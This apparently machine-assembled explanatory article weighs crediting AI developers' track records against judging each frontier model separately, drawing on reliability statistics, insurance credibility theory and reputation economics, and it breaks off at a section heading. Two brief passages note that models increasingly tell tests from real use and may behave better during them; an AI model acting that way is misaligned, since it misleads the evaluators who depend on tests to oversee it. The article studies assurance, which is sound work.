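# Developer track records and model-by-model assessment in AI safety assurance

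## What it means to credit a developer or to judge a model

In AI safety, assurance means giving other people justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Regulators, outside testers and AI companies all do some of it. The hardest cases concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A reviewer deciding whether such a model may go into use can examine both the model and the company behind it, including the company's track record, which is its observed history of safety results, incidents, disclosures and promises kept or broken. The question of how far that record may replace tests of the model is new in AI law, though a similar question has long arisen in finance, medicine and aviation.

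Suppose two developers submit models to the same reviewer, and both models get identical results on tests for hacking skill, help with biological weapons and resistance to misuse. One developer has released eight models in five years without a known serious incident, and the other has never released anything. The reviewer gives reputational credit if it eases the checks on the first developer's model because of that track record. In model-level assessment, the reviewer looks only at evidence about each model.

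### Four kinds of evidence

The established company's reputation combines several things, and people who argue about "track records" often mean different ones.

A developer's track record, in the strict sense, consists of past outcomes: incidents, disclosures, and commitments the company met or dropped. What gets recorded depends heavily on who keeps the record. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that developers have little reason to publicise their own failures, because disclosure hurts their reputation and competitors may keep quiet about theirs. A record with no incidents may therefore reflect either careful development or unreported failures. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem. Developers that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of the European Union's voluntary rulebook for general-purpose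 AI (GPAI), normally have two days to report that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Present procedures are what the company does now: how it tests, who can stop a release, and how it guards its systems. Its safety framework describes much of this, setting out the company's published rules for testing its models and responding when they become dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. But a framework states intentions, and Bengio and colleagues also cite a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst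 on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Evidence about a predecessor model, an earlier model by the same developer, is easy to confuse with the company's record, since both lie in the past. But it concerns an artefact: its test results, its risk analysis, its months in use. Signatories of the EU code may reuse such evidence. They can name a "safe reference model", which must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. A new model then counts as similarly safe if

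- the developer foresees no materially different route to harm,
- the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks, give or take a negligible margin or a harmless gain, and
- no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies for the exemption needs no outside evaluators and no published summary of its risk report. The exemption is of little use for a model much stronger than the last one, and none of its conditions concerns the company's past conduct.

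Evidence about a particular model comes mostly from evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. A low score is weak evidence if the testers did not try hard, so signatories of the code must test with as much skill as the attackers they worry about and, where appropriate, give their testers the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Even then, evaluations have gaps. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

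Identical scores for the two developers' models show only how the models compare. The reviewer can also inspect the newcomer's procedures, with the same checklist and in the same week, and so learn much of what people hope to learn from a famous name. The newcomer cannot supply past outcomes or an earlier model. But developer-level assessment covers a company's safety procedures, security and management as well as its history, so most of it can be done before the company has a track record.

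The idea of assessing developers predates the laws on frontier AI. Avin and colleagues, updating a 59-author report from 2020, observed that over 80 organisations had adopted AI ethics principles, often without specifying how to put them into practice. They drew on research showing that trust in an artefact rests mainly on competence and reliability, while trust in people and institutions also rests on motives and integrity. Their proposals included third-party audits, bounties for finding flaws, shared records of incidents and "red teams", professionals who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The results could guide users, employees, investors and regulators. The proposals mostly left motives aside, and they did not include reputational credit, which would give a company with good results lighter checks on its next product.

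### From training to release

Developers seldom build a model from nothing and seldom leave it alone once it exists, so "the next model" needs a definition.

Development begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next fragment of text from close to the whole internet. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Pretraining once took roughly 99 percent of the computing power, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). By 2025, observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow. During development, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that can each run as a model.

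Under the EU code, signatories run light evaluations at trigger points they set in advance, such as a certain amount of computing power or a stage of development, and carry out a full risk assessment before the model reaches the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code's safety rules, sets out this sequence.

By the time a model is released, the company's own staff may have been using it for weeks to write code or do research. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this internal deployment. California's frontier AI law, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. It separately requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. *Delaying Internal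 Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), proposes a stricter rule. Staff could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days, initially ten, after the developer files the checkpoint's digital fingerprint with an auditor. The wait would be the same regardless of the developer's track record.

Release can also be gradual. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). After release, developers keep changing the weights, the tools a model can use and the safeguards around it.

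One name can therefore cover many versions. Under the EU code's glossary, variants with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards can all belong to the same model, but in a comparison between models, "model" means a single version. The California Legislature applied its publication duties to new and "substantially modified" models, and left large developers to describe in their own frameworks when a modification is substantial enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that any general definition will work, since a strict one would require paperwork for every tweak and a loose one could miss the changes that matter. A functional definition works best for questions of credit. The next model is any version that a developer puts to use, inside or outside the company, after changes large enough that earlier test results may no longer describe it. Adding a tool or leaving out a safeguard can be a large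 enough change.

### Degrees of credit

Reputational credit runs from nothing at all to leaving the whole decision to the developer.

| Degree | What a good record buys |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing. The company faces the same tests, wait and inspections as a newcomer. |
| Faster decision | The reviewer asks for the same evidence but takes the file first. |
| Fewer tests | The reviewer drops some evaluations, or accepts the company's own results. |
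| Rarer inspection | Inspectors come less often or check a smaller sample. |
| Presumption of compliance | The reviewer assumes that the company meets its duties until someone shows otherwise. |
| Self-certification | The company declares that its model meets the standard, and the declaration replaces the review. |
| Full delegation | The company chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether the model passed. |

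The order in the middle is rough, because self-certification with heavy fines for false statements may put more pressure on a company than an inspection every five years. A faster decision reduces safety unless the reviewer still reads everything, since skimming has the same effect as cutting tests.

Some arrangements resemble entries in this table, although developers don't earn them through good conduct. The European Commission presents the EU code as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, the Union's main AI law. That comes close to a presumption of compliance, but a provider gets it by following the code, whatever its history. US officials have been considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body that would write binding rules and enforce them under a supervising agency. This would give the industry considerable power, but in the version Lawfare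 describes, the rules would bind all frontier developers, and a company could appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

The phrase "trusted partners" in a US executive order of June 2026 is also easy to misread. The order set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. Participating developers are asked to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before anyone else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the trusted partners are the firms next in line for early access, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The phrase does not refer to developers whose word the government has agreed to accept.

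### Who is covered, and how much they must prove

Debates over "regulating companies or models" are often about which companies a law covers. Reputational credit is relevant only to the separate question of how much proof a covered company must give.

California's law shows the difference. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, lawmakers drew the definitions to cover a select group of developers. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" one, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a safety framework. With each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.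 These heavier duties depend on the developer's size, and ten years without an incident would not reduce them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argue that regulation should mainly target large AI companies rather than models, also separate the question of which companies to cover from what those companies should have to do. As an example of a trigger for coverage, they offer annual spending of more than $1 billion on advanced AI research. They take no position on the requirements, and the options they list range from simple disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants. A legislature could therefore adopt their trigger and still demand new proof for every model. The EU's trigger instead concerns the model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The code also allows for simpler compliance by small and medium-sized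 firms, based on their size and not on how careful they have been.

The word "trust" blurs the distinction further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the claims. California gives every covered company that trust from the first day because the companies hold much of the expertise. New York and Illinois have since built similar frameworks.

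### The case for credit and the case for independence

The practical argument for crediting a developer's track record is that competent evaluators are scarce. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the code's drafting wanted the European Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. Reviewers who spend a month repeating tests on a careful company's minor update have a month less to examine a company they know nothing about.

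Some dangers do not show up in any test of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a developer that guards a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, one that fails to vet staff who later sabotage its safety systems, and one that quietly abolishes an internal body meant to prevent such things. These are good reasons to examine the company, but weaker reasons to treat it leniently. An inspector needs to know whether the secret is safe today, and learns more about that from the company's present procedures than from past outcomes.

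Supporters of credit can also point to incentives. If careful and careless companies face identical checks, the regulator does not reward care, and a company that honestly reports an incident gets only embarrassment. Lighter checks for companies with good records would give them a benefit they could lose.

Those who want each model judged independently reply that the models under review keep changing even when the developer stays the same. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, which did better on many tasks when it had more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Most of what reviewers had learned from OpenAI's earlier models was about systems without this ability to reason before answering.

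A company can also take advantage of a good reputation. It can earn trust with models too weak to do much harm, then rely on that trust when a dangerous one is ready. New managers can also inherit a reputation built on practices they have dropped. The Federation of American Scientists objects to accepting AI outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith" when verifiable evidence could be used instead.

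Relying on track records can also be unfair to newcomers, who cannot have a record before they have a product. They may not even know what a good record would consist of. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models was still secret in September 2026. The companies that had read it were large, and most open-source developers had not seen a preview.

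The disagreement over the two developers with identical scores is about whether the established firm's eight uneventful releases justify lighter treatment. Once the reviewer has tested both models and inspected both companies, those releases justify it only if they provide information about the ninth that the tests and inspection did not.

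## How much a clean record says about the next model

Insurers, nuclear regulators and aircraft engineers have had to decide how much a run without accidents should count in favour of what comes next. Their methods apply to AI developers if each release counts as a trial in which the model either has a serious hidden defect or does not. A serious hidden defect here means a flaw that could cause grave harm and that the developer did not find before release.

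### What zero failures rule out

Suppose every model from one developer has the same chance p of such a defect, whatever happened with the others. Then the chance of n sound models in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long clean run unlikely, and statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce the run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

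(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After twelve clean releases, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of a developer's models with serious defects is 22 percent. A developer with serious defects in 22 percent of its models would still have twelve clean releases one time in twenty. For the established firm in the earlier example, which has eight clean releases, the upper bound is 31 percent.

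For long runs, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Bringing the bound under 5 percent requires 59 clean releases, and bringing it under 1 percent requires 299, which is far more frontier models than any company has released.

The bound is the worst rate that fits the record reasonably well, but a reviewer may prefer a best guess. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how far to trust the next product of a development method that had always succeeded. If the assessor initially treats every success rate as equally likely, the expected chance of another success after n in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twelve models without a defect, that is 13/14, which leaves about a 7 percent chance that the next model has one. But a reviewer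 of AI models usually knows more than this assumes, because other developers have released models too.

### Borrowing from other developers

A haulage firm that has had no accidents in three years may be careful or lucky. Its insurer cannot tell which, so it sets the premium by mixing the firm's own claims with the average for similar firms. In the 1960s the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann worked out how much weight the firm's own history deserves:

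estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, where Z = n/(n + k).

Actuaries call Z the credibility of the history. The number k is the variance within developers divided by the variance between them. The variance within developers is the scatter that chance produces in one developer's results when its underlying defect rate is constant. The variance between developers measures how much their underlying rates differ. When developers are nearly alike, k is large and a clean run is mostly luck, but the run becomes more informative as the differences between developers grow and k shrinks.

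The rest of this section uses an invented example in which 5 percent of all models have a serious hidden defect and individual developers' defect rates follow a Beta(1, 19) distribution. Half the developers have a rate below 3.6 percent, and one in twenty has a rate above 14.6 percent. The variance within developers is 0.0452 and the variance between them is 0.00226, so k = 20.

Twelve clean releases give Z = 12/32 = 0.375. The developer's own defect rate is zero, so the estimate is 0.625 × 5 percent, or 3.1 percent. One defect among the twelve would have raised the estimate to 6.3 percent, above the 5 percent for a developer with no record.

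These results depend heavily on k. If the average were still 5 percent but developers differed much more, so that k = 4, twelve clean releases would lower the estimate to 1.3 percent. With k = 200, they would lower it only to 4.7 percent. Nobody can work out k from one company's history, however long, because that requires defect rates from many developers. A later section looks at what researchers have measured.

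### The record beside a test

The reviewer may also have a test that catches 80 percent of serious defects and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound models. Of 10,000 models from developers without a record, 500 are defective, and the test misses 100 of those. Of the 9,500 sound models, 9,025 pass. So 100 of the 9,125 models that pass are defective, or 1.1 percent. For the developer with twelve clean releases, the same calculation starts from 3.1 percent and gives 0.7 percent.

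The table shows the chance of a serious hidden defect in the invented example. The middle row is for a reviewer who thinks the old models are only loosely comparable to the new one and counts each as a quarter of a trial, so twelve releases count as three.

| The developer's record | No test | Passed a test that catches 20% of defects | Passed a test that catches 80% of defects |
|---|---|---|---|
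| None | 5.0% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Twelve clean releases, each counted as a quarter | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Twelve clean releases, counted in full | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0.7% |

A newcomer's model that has passed the good test has a 1.1 percent chance of being defective, which is lower than the chance for an established developer's untested model. This is a strong argument against letting the record replace the test, but a weaker one against using the record at all, because among models that pass, a clean history still lowers the expected defect rate from 1.1 percent to 0.7 percent.

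A clean record is stronger evidence than a pass on a poor test. If the test catches 20 percent of defects, a pass leaves a 4.2 percent chance of a defect, which is higher than the chance left by the record alone. The two are equally strong evidence when the test catches about 42 percent of defects. If the old models count for only a quarter as much, the test needs to catch only 18 percent to match the record.

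Detection may well be that poor for some defects, particularly if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it. The developer's record may then be less informative too, because a defect that escapes skilled testers may also escape the public.

### Where the arithmetic can fail

The formulas assume that each of a developer's models has the same chance of a serious defect, though the models need not behave alike. A new training method, a rushed release or the loss of an experienced team can change that chance. Earlier models may also have been too weak to help anyone build a weapon. Such a model cannot have a serious defect of that kind, however careless its developer was, so its clean record does not count as a trial. If eight of the twelve past models were too weak, only four count, and the estimate rises from 3.1 to 4.2 percent.

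How much to discount a clean record because the next model is different is a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Strigini distinguished the error that comes from a small sample of past products from the harder problem that the new product may not belong to the population sampled. They asked how similar building an automatic landing system is, if at all, to building a fly-by-wire system, which controls an aircraft through computers. They knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity of software products, the processes that produced them or the problems they were meant to solve.

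Engineers of physical machines can often avoid this problem by changing one part at a time. They redesign the weakest part, test it separately and leave the improved machine in service long enough to build its own record. This approach works only while the parts interact in simple ways, and it transfers poorly to software. In some large systems, reliability eventually levels off because each new fix is as likely to do harm as good. Training a new AI model from scratch replaces all the weights at once, so there is no single improved part to test.

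The arithmetic also assumes that any serious defect in a past model would be known by now. If only half of such defects would be, twelve apparently clean releases lower the estimate to 3.9 percent instead of 3.1. If only one in ten would be, the estimate is 4.7 percent, and the record is almost worthless as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, met the same difficulty when they used a development process's past products as evidence for its next one. An assessor never learns which of those products were free of faults, only that they have run for a long time without failing.

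A log of failures can also mislead if it leaves out what kind they were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that decides whether to overrule a self-driving car. The monitor can step in needlessly or fail to step in when it should, and a coarse log records both as failures. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. An AI developer's incident list has the same weakness if it does not distinguish refusals of harmless requests from answers to harmful ones.

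Finally, the pieces of evidence must be independent. Twelve releases built on three base models may share their defects, and if they do, they count as three trials, which brings the estimate back to 4.3 percent. The record and the test can also overlap. If the developer ran the reviewer's test before submitting the model and fixed everything it flagged, the model will pass the reviewer's run too. That pass adds no information, so the chance of a defect stays at 3.1 percent instead of dropping to 0.7 percent.

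### Rare catastrophes

A defect rate of 5 percent is high enough for a dozen releases to provide some information. If one model in 10,000 has a defect that could cause a catastrophe, and developers differ in the same proportion as before, then k = 10,000, and twelve clean releases lower the estimate only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,012. A reviewer would need about 30,000 clean releases to bring the 95 percent bound down to 1 in 10,000 from releases alone.

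Counting hours of use instead of releases gives far larger numbers, but Littlewood and Strigini showed why even those support only weak predictions. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing and the assessor has no other evidence, their model of complete ignorance gives a chance of t₀/(t + t₀) that it will run for a further time t without failing. When t = t₀, that chance is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify an even bet on the next thousand and worse odds for any longer period.

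Civil aviation standards require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying over thirty years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure from a single system. To show by observation alone that a system has a median time to failure of a billion hours, engineers would have to watch it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

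Strong prior beliefs can fill the gap, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on them. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must in effect believe in the million hours before the test begins. Combining several kinds of good evidence doesn't add much either. A company with a long successful history in the field, whose new product also passes a long test, deserves more confidence than either fact alone would justify, but not dramatically more. The American Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year before the large outage of 15 January 1990.

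The same limits apply to AI models with huge numbers of users. A billion conversations without a catastrophe put the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of catastrophe at 3 per billion conversations. Even if the next model is no worse than the old one, a rate at that bound would mean about thirty catastrophes in ten billion conversations.

In draft guidance from 1991, Britain's nuclear inspectors barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it through separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

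### Replacing a proven system

The research most relevant to the next model is about replacing a proven system with one that its makers believe is better. This question has become more pressing because most established ways of checking safety-critical software cannot be used with machine learning. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that safety arguments for self-driving cars therefore have to rely more on evidence from operation.

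Much of this work uses conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with evidence. Beta(1, 19) in the invented example is such a prior, and no reviewer could defend its exact shape. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what they can justify, for example that they are 80 percent sure the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation then considers every prior consistent with that statement and gives the worst result.

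This can make a clean record worthless as evidence. The reviewer in the invented example may be able to defend the 5 percent average but not know how much developers differ from it. In the worst case, all developers are exactly alike, so twelve clean releases are pure luck and the estimate stays at 5 percent.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to two systems built to the same requirements and used in the same environment, such as an old and a new emergency shutdown system for a reactor. In one case, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse than the old.

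Before any test of the new system, the expected failure probability under those two beliefs could be as high as 11 percent. Most of that comes from the 10 percent chance that the new system is worse than the old, because the assessor's beliefs don't limit how much worse it could be. After ten failure-free tests the worst case drops to about 0.5 percent, and after 1,000 it is 0.104 percent. However many failure-free tests follow, it never drops below 0.1 percent, the figure the assessor accepted for the old system, because a new system that is no worse than the old one could still be equally bad.

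Knowing more about the old system removes this floor. If the assessor can also justify a 50 percent chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 failure-free tests of the new one bring the worst case down to 0.0037 percent. Justifying that chance for any complex software would require knowing a lot about it.

Littlewood and colleagues also proved that it is optimistic to start a new system off with the old one's distribution of likely failure rates and then update that with new tests. The method seems prudent when an assessor is completely certain that the new system is no worse than the old, but it is optimistic even then. In one example, the old system has an expected failure probability of about 1 in 1,000 and the new one passes 100,000 tests. For one such distribution, the ordinary update gives the new system an expected failure probability of 0.9 in 100,000, while the conservative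 answer is 2.6 in 100,000, about three times as high.

Believing that a new system is no worse than the old one does not imply that it is better by any particular amount. Tests soon rule out high failure rates for the new system, but the assessor's beliefs justify no more confidence that it is excellent than they already had in the old system. The ordinary update adds that confidence anyway. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it takes its last model's estimated risk as a safe starting point for the next one because it is sure the next one is safer.

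Doubt about the improvement can make the conservative method require more tests than a calculation that ignores the old system. At 90 percent confidence that the new system is no worse, claiming a failure probability of 1.14 in 10,000 takes 100,000 clean tests, whereas the zero-failure formula at 99 percent confidence gives about 40,000. With full confidence in the improvement, the old record reduces the tests needed for a claim of 2.63 in 100,000 from 175,000 to 100,000.

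### When old evidence may count

Standards bodies have tended to be strict about evidence from earlier use. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts experience as "proven in use" only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, thought this was too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but they argued that this is rare, so the old evidence still has some value. They wanted assessors to state exactly why they expect the new system to be no worse, since similar-sounding reasons can support very different claims.

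One reason to expect a new system to be at least as safe as the old one is that a better process produced it, with better methods, tools and staff. That reasoning applies to systems in general, but the old system may have been an unusually good product of its process and the new one an unusually bad product of the better process. A much stronger reason applies when engineers keep the old system and add an independent monitor that can only step in to make it safe. Unless the monitor itself introduces a fault, the new arrangement can fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too.

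*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) describes a strange consequence of this difference. When the assessor had only the general kind of reason, further failure-free operation of the old system eventually reduced confidence in the new one. In one scenario, confidence rose until the old system had handled about 500 million demands without failing, then began to decline.

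The result follows from the assumption, though it looks absurd. The assessor believed that a system of the new type is usually better than one of the old type. The more evidence there is that this particular old system is exceptionally good, the less likely the new one is to be better. In the worst case, the new system is worse than the old one and also fails to meet the required standard.

The effect disappears under "unconditional improvement", where the assessor can say that the new version is no worse with some probability φ, whatever the old version's true failure rate. Good evidence about the old version then never lowers confidence in the new one. As the old version's clean record grows without limit, the worst-case confidence that the untested new version meets its target approaches φ. If φ is 90 percent, even an infinitely long record supports only 90 percent confidence. Testing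 the new version directly can raise confidence further. For a target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands and a design goal of 1 in 10,000, the paper's formula gives about 96 percent after 1,000 clean tests of the new version.

An improvement is unconditional if the new system is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. For AI models, a new safeguard around unchanged weights fits this best, such as a filter that can block an answer but not alter it. A newly trained model is much more like the product of a supposedly better process, and its developer can seldom claim unconditional improvement.

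The environment can change while the system stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer traffic in the same city. Adverse scenarios make up 14 percent of winter scenarios and 9 percent of summer ones, so the assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor is evaluating the claim that the car fails in at most 1 summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence in that claim is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 percent. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

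Even with identical software and a milder season, each old observation was worth roughly an eighth of a new one. That rate depends on the numbers chosen for the example, but it makes the table's discount of a quarter look generous for a new AI model, where the system itself changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave that case to future work. Judgements that an environment is milder can also be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues recall that engineers reused an inertial platform from the Ariane IV rocket in Ariane V because they wrongly believed the new rocket would be no harder on it.

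### Applications to AI models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, mostly one model at a time. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as the chance that it completes a given number of future tasks without failing. This chance depends on the mix of tasks, since a model that is reliable for programmers may not be reliable for lawyers. The method groups related tasks, so that results in one programming language inform the estimate for another. It also starts from a range of priors and reports a range of estimates.

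An assessor could use those priors to account for what they know about a developer, although the method was built to assess the model, not the company. The method also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. This excludes long-running agents, whose mistakes can compound and which cause much of the current concern about frontier models.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) rejects any standard discount for age and argues that whether old evidence survives an update depends on the claim it supports. Findings about accuracy, refusal behaviour or a system's inability to do some task are highly sensitive to a new release, whereas findings about people, institutions and ways of working may hold for longer. On that view, the single discount of a quarter in the invented example is too crude. Evidence that a company investigates incidents properly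 might keep most of its value from one model to the next, while evidence that its last model could not write a working cyberattack might keep almost none.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes a similar distinction within a single evaluation. After an update, testers can often reuse the task definitions, the scoring rules and the evidence about parts of the workflow that stayed the same. But if the tested version has changed materially, they need new evidence for claims about what the model produces. This reuse saves effort without relying on the developer's reputation, and a newcomer that adopts a published test saves much of the same effort.

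The problem is harder if AI systems help build their successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a property verified in one version must be checked again when later versions inherit, combine or transform its changes. To judge whether the improvement process is safe, an assessor has to examine the later candidates it generates and accepts. A developer's record is also evidence about a process for making models, and that process may have changed along with the models.

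A model can also build up its own record. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposed doing this for self-driving cars by starting with a small fleet and using safe operation to justify each increase in scale. The staggered launch of GPT-5.6 followed a similar pattern.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows roughly how slowly such a rollout would have to go if it relied on operating history alone. If a system has run without failure and an assessor has no other evidence, letting it run for as long again carries an even chance of failure. Extending the run by only a tenth still carries a 9 percent chance, which is far too high if the failure would be catastrophic. Even a cautious rollout therefore needs support from tests and safeguards.

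## How rewarding a good record changes incentives and competition

The calculations so far treated a developer's defect rate as fixed and used its record to infer that rate. The rate can change once a regulator rewards good records. Developers may take more care to earn the reward, but they may also hide failures to keep it, or relax once they have it. The reward also affects competitors that have no record.

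### When a good name keeps a firm careful

Economists first developed this argument for ordinary goods whose quality buyers cannot check before paying. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagined a market where no court enforces promises and managers do not value honesty for its own sake. Buyers in this market tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them by the next period.

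Even if every customer hears when a firm cheats, firms have no reason to stay honest once competition has pushed the price down to cost. A firm that earns nothing extra from honest sales loses nothing when its customers leave, so it may as well cheat once and leave the market. Honesty is more profitable only if the price stays far enough above cost that the future profits a firm would lose by cheating are worth more than the immediate gain. Klein and Leffler traced the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages partly because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

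Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large the extra profit must be. Suppose a good product costs c to make and the worst legal one costs c₀. A firm with a good name can pass off the worst product as a good one for a single period before buyers notice. It does better by staying honest as long as the price is at least

c + r(c − c₀),

where r is the interest rate per period. Cheating saves the firm c − c₀, and the premium it needs is the interest on that saving. A new firm must at first sell good products at the price of the worst ones, and the later premium exactly repays that early loss.

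Shapiro also considered buyers who sometimes miss a fall in quality, as they might with a safety feature. If they notice it with probability p, the premium must be 1/p times as large. For a developer tempted to cut corners on safety, the condition for staying careful becomes

p × π/r ≥ g.

Here π is the extra profit the company earns each year because people trust it, r is its discount rate, p is the chance that a lapse is discovered and ends that trust, and g is the one-time gain from cutting corners. The ratio π/r is the present value of earning π every year indefinitely.

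A hypothetical developer that earns an extra $40 million a year from being trusted, and discounts the future at 10 percent, has a reputation worth $400 million. If half of all lapses are discovered, and discovery destroys that reputation, cutting corners costs the developer $200 million on average. That would not deter it from skipping a round of safety work if doing so gained it $500 million. Better detection alone would not help, because even certain discovery would cost only $400 million.

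### What a fast lane changes

A fast review lane for developers with good records raises the premium, π. If releasing models earlier is worth another $60 million a year, the premium becomes $100 million and the expected loss from a lapse rises to $500 million, which is just enough.

Drug companies already have a similar incentive, even without a formal lane. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that these companies make more profit from their newest products than from older ones, partly because of patents. Even a profitable company therefore depends on future approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This gives it a strong incentive to behave well, because the regulator's good opinion can make approval more likely and faster.

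A race to release raises g, the gain from skipping safety work. If launching before a rival would win customers who then stay, g might rise to $900 million, and the developer would skip the work despite the fast lane. The fast lane also tends to be worth most when safety work is most tempting to skip, because both depend on how valuable speed is.

A badly designed fast lane can weaken the incentive to be careful. If the lane is faster because it requires fewer tests, fewer lapses will be detected. With p at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the $100 million premium produces an expected loss of only $300 million, and the developer would need a premium of about $167 million to stay careful. A lane that only moves a company's file to the front of the queue raises the premium, π, without changing the chance of detection, p. The incentive argument therefore supports faster decisions much better than it supports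 dropping tests.

Incident reports raise a similar problem. If a developer loses its whole premium of $100 million a year after one reported incident, reporting honestly costs it $1 billion in present value. Developers often learn of their own near misses before anyone else, so a harsh rule may mainly encourage them to keep quiet. A regulator could instead give credit for prompt reports and repairs, and withdraw it for concealment, but this would reward candour rather than a low number of failures.

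Shapiro's formula suggests another remedy, which is to raise the minimum standard. This raises c₀, so cheating saves less and a smaller premium keeps the firm honest. Suppose every model had to pass a test that exposed the crudest shortcuts, reducing the gain from cutting corners from $500 million to $150 million. The original premium of $40 million a year would then be enough, even without a fast lane, because the expected loss of $200 million exceeds the gain.

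Shapiro pointed out that a higher minimum quality standard also removes products some buyers would have liked and lowers the value of firms' existing reputations. A well-regarded AI developer may therefore have reason to oppose strict tests for everyone, even if its own models would pass them easily.

### How firms use up a reputation

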